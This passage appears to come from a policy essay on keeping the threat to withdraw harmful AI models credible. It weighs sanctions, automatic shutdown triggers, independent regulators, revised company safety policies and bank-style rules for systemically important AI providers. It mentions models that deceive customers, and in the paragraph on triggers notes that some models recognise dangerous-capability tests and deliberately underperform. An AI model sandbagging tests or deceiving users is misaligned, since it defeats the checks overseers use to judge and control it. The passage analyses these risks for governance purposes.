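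Mild sanctions can also give a user time to prepare for withdrawal. The bank could remove its model's permission to answer questions about fees and give the supplier four months to correct the model. Meanwhile, the bank would spend the $2 million needed to hire and train replacements. If the supplier failed, the bank could withdraw the model without leaving any work undone. This would reduce the total cost of withdrawal from $10 million to $2 million, which is less than the $3 million the bank would lose by keeping a deceptive model. If the supplier succeeded, much of the $2 million would have served only to show the supplier that the threat was real.

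A restriction works only if it contains the harm while it is in force. Halving the number of questions people can ask a model roughly halves the harm from wrong answers about fees. The same limit hardly reduces the danger from a model that gives out instructions for a weapon, because an attacker may need only one answer. A fine doesn't contain the harm either, since it changes what the developer does next time but leaves the dangerous model running. The overseer therefore still needs to be able to withdraw a model quickly for flaws of this kind, even if it handles all others with smaller penalties.

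Mild sanctions can also become an excuse. An official who can always impose another fine may never order a withdrawal, and developers will notice. The overseer can reduce this danger by announcing in advance which failures lead to a harsher sanction, for example that a model still deceiving customers after two attempts at repair will be withdrawn.

### Binding the overseer in advance

Such announcements help only if they are costly to abandon. Suppose that breaking a commitment would cost the overseer K, in lawsuits, lost votes or embarrassment. It then carries out the sanction as long as

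C ≤ B + K.

If B is $4 billion and K is $1 billion, the commitment keeps the threat credible until withdrawal costs $5 billion, rather than $4 billion. This delays the moment when the overseer backs down, but growing dependence can still push the cost past $5 billion.

An automatic trigger is meant to make K large by removing the decision whether to withdraw. For example, a law might require a model to go offline whenever auditors find that it deceives more than 1% of customers. The drawback is that false alarms would shut down sound models. Suppose a regulator monitors 100 models, two of which are seriously flawed, and the trigger catches 90% of flawed models but also fires for 3% of sound ones. On average, it will shut down 1.8 flawed models and 2.9 sound ones. If each shutdown costs $1 billion, the trigger is worth having only if the flawed models it catches would have done an average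 of at least $2.6 billion of harm each.

A trigger costs less on average if it first restricts the model while inspectors check the result, and leads to withdrawal only if they confirm a flaw. If the restriction costs $50 million, the average total cost falls from $4.7 billion to $2 billion, and the harm needed to justify the trigger falls to about $1.1 billion for each flawed model. But someone has to confirm the flaw, which gives the overseer another chance to back down.

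People also react to triggers before they fire. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges began closing for the day whenever an index of large companies fell by 7%. This happened twice in the first four trading days, probably in part because investors hurried to sell before the exchanges closed, and the authorities suspended the rule. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, expects AI developers to respond similarly to sudden thresholds, by racing to get ahead of them or hiding their progress. He would base most requirements on measurements averaged over recent weeks or months, and keep sudden triggers for cases such as a model failing a test for a dangerous ability. Even then, he notes, some models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, so the trigger might not fire when it should.

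Another option is to give the decision to somebody who does not bear the cost. Governments did this when they let central banks set interest rates, and countries with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation. Suppose that withdrawing a model would prevent $2 billion of harm, cost its customers $1 billion, and cost the developer $3 billion in revenue, most of which would go to its rivals. The developer would not withdraw the model, but an independent body that ignored the lost revenue would. If the customers would lose $4 billion instead, a body that weighed their losses properly would refuse too. Delegation therefore helps when the developer would refuse only because of its own lost revenue. When withdrawal would cost the public more than the harm it prevents, an independent body would have to ignore the public's losses to carry out the threat, and few people would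 want it to.

Even a formally independent board can also give way under pressure. OpenAI's non-profit board, most of whose members had no financial stake in the company, dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Although this case concerned an executive rather than a model, a board that tried to withdraw its company's most profitable model would probably face similar pressure.

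Mehta warns that a government could use a powerful independent body to punish developers that had fallen out of favour. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this risk is real. Developers that expect arbitrary punishment also have less reason to behave well, because good behaviour would not protect them. Mehta proposes that courts review the body's decisions and that its powers expire unless the legislature renews them.

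### Promises that AI companies made and revised

AI companies have published commitments of their own, and some have not lasted. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training or releasing more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In May 2025 it narrowed one of the policy's security standards to exclude theft by some employees. About a week later it released the first model to which it applied that standard. Mehta reports that version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced the commitments to pause with plans for future safety work and regular reports on risk. By late May the policy had reached version 3.3.

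In April 2025, OpenAI changed its policy to let it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before relaxing them, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the change in requirements publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These revisions may have been reasonable. If one developer pauses and its rivals continue, the world may be little safer, so the benefit of keeping the promise falls just as the cost rises. The reports that Anthropic now publishes also give outsiders such as METR something to examine. But a company that can rewrite its own policy faces only a small K, mostly embarrassment. Both revisions also concern competition between developers, the pressure that everybody could foresee when the companies wrote their policies.

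The commitments were mainly about future models. Withdrawing a model that customers already use would be more painful, so a promise to do that would probably be even weaker unless someone else could enforce it. A developer could put the promise in its contracts, for example by agreeing to pay for customers' move to another supplier if auditors found serious deception. Customers could then sue if the developer broke the promise, and the payment would also reduce what withdrawal costs them.

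### Obligations that grow with a provider's importance

Regulators could also try to limit the cost of withdrawing a model before it gets too high. Since the 2008 crisis, the world's most important banks have had to hold extra capital, from 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, depending on which of five groups they belong to. Chin and colleagues explain that regulators keep the highest group empty so that any bank thinking of growing into it knows how much extra capital it would have to hold. They suggest that more important AI companies should likewise have greater obligations, and that governments should help new competitors enter the market.

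Mehta makes a more detailed proposal. It would create a category of "systemically important AI institution" for developers whose failure would have wide effects, including those whose models are built into much other software. It would also measure how far the damage from a misbehaving model could spread, as

ECAR = C × A × R.

Here C is the computing power used to train the model (not the cost of withdrawal), A its freedom to act alone, and R its reach among users and other software. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. If an unchanged model's reach rises from 0.1 to 0.6, its score rises sixfold, and its developer must accept more testing, audits and restrictions. Mehta designed this scheme for models that developers use internally and would extend it to public releases later.

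The formula can miss a rise in dependence because the most widely used model always has an R of 1. That model's score would not change even if the whole economy came to rely twice as heavily on AI. A better measure would be how long customers would need to replace the model, which is T in the earlier formula. Mehta's version of a bank's "living will" would help to estimate that time. It would require developers to write plans for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model, and he expects that writing them would reveal dependencies that nobody had noticed.

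Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks has limits. Auditors can check a bank's capital in its accounts, but estimates of a model's autonomy or reach depend on judgement, and developers have a reason to choose flattering assumptions. The scores could therefore look rigorous without being so. AI also changes within weeks or months, which leaves supervisors much less time to act than they have during a credit boom.

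The Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI rules should apply to companies instead of individual models, for example to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Financial regulation often works this way, because products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. The same reasoning applies to exit plans. A bank may change models several times a year but keep the same supplier, so a duty placed on the supplier does not lapse with each new version. A regulator can also fine a company or order it to improve its management without switching anything off.

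Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts already know how to deal with such tricks, and that there are too few leading developers for one to hide. A more serious problem for keeping withdrawal credible is that research spending is a poor measure of how much people depend on a model. A small company whose model read scans in half of a country's hospitals might spend far less than $1 billion and still be very hard to replace.

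### Whether an official list protects the companies on it

Any scheme of this kind has to identify the important companies, which may then conclude that they are safe. O'Hara and Shaw found that shares in eleven American banks rose when officials effectively named them as banks they would not let fail. Britain's Treasury lists suppliers because losing their services could threaten the financial system. A supplier could reasonably take its listing as official confirmation that regulators would be reluctant to remove it. British law lets the regulators forbid a listed supplier to serve financial firms, but few people would expect them to use that power against a company that runs much of the country's banking.

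Later American experience is more encouraging. After 2010, officials designated several large nonbank financial companies for stricter supervision because their failure could endanger the financial system. The insurer MetLife got its designation overturned in court in 2016. The same year GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, escaped its designation by selling most of its business. Neither would have gone to such trouble if designation had mainly been a promise of rescue. Unlike the eleven banks, which had received protection without any new obligations, both companies faced obligations that they thought outweighed the protection.

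DORA's list may be closer to the earlier case. PayTechLaw notes that suppliers can volunteer for it, which would make sense only if some expected the benefit of the status to outweigh the burden of inspections. The remedy is to make listing expensive for hard-to-replace suppliers, for instance by requiring them to pay for their customers' exit rehearsals.

Regulators should also let a supplier off the list once most of its customers have shown in rehearsals that they can manage without it. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* says that the Treasury can remove a supplier as markets change. Under this rule, an AI developer that wanted fewer obligations would have a reason to help its customers prepare. The developer in the earlier example, which would have paid up to $2 million to make its model harder for the bank to remove, might instead spend money on making removal easier.
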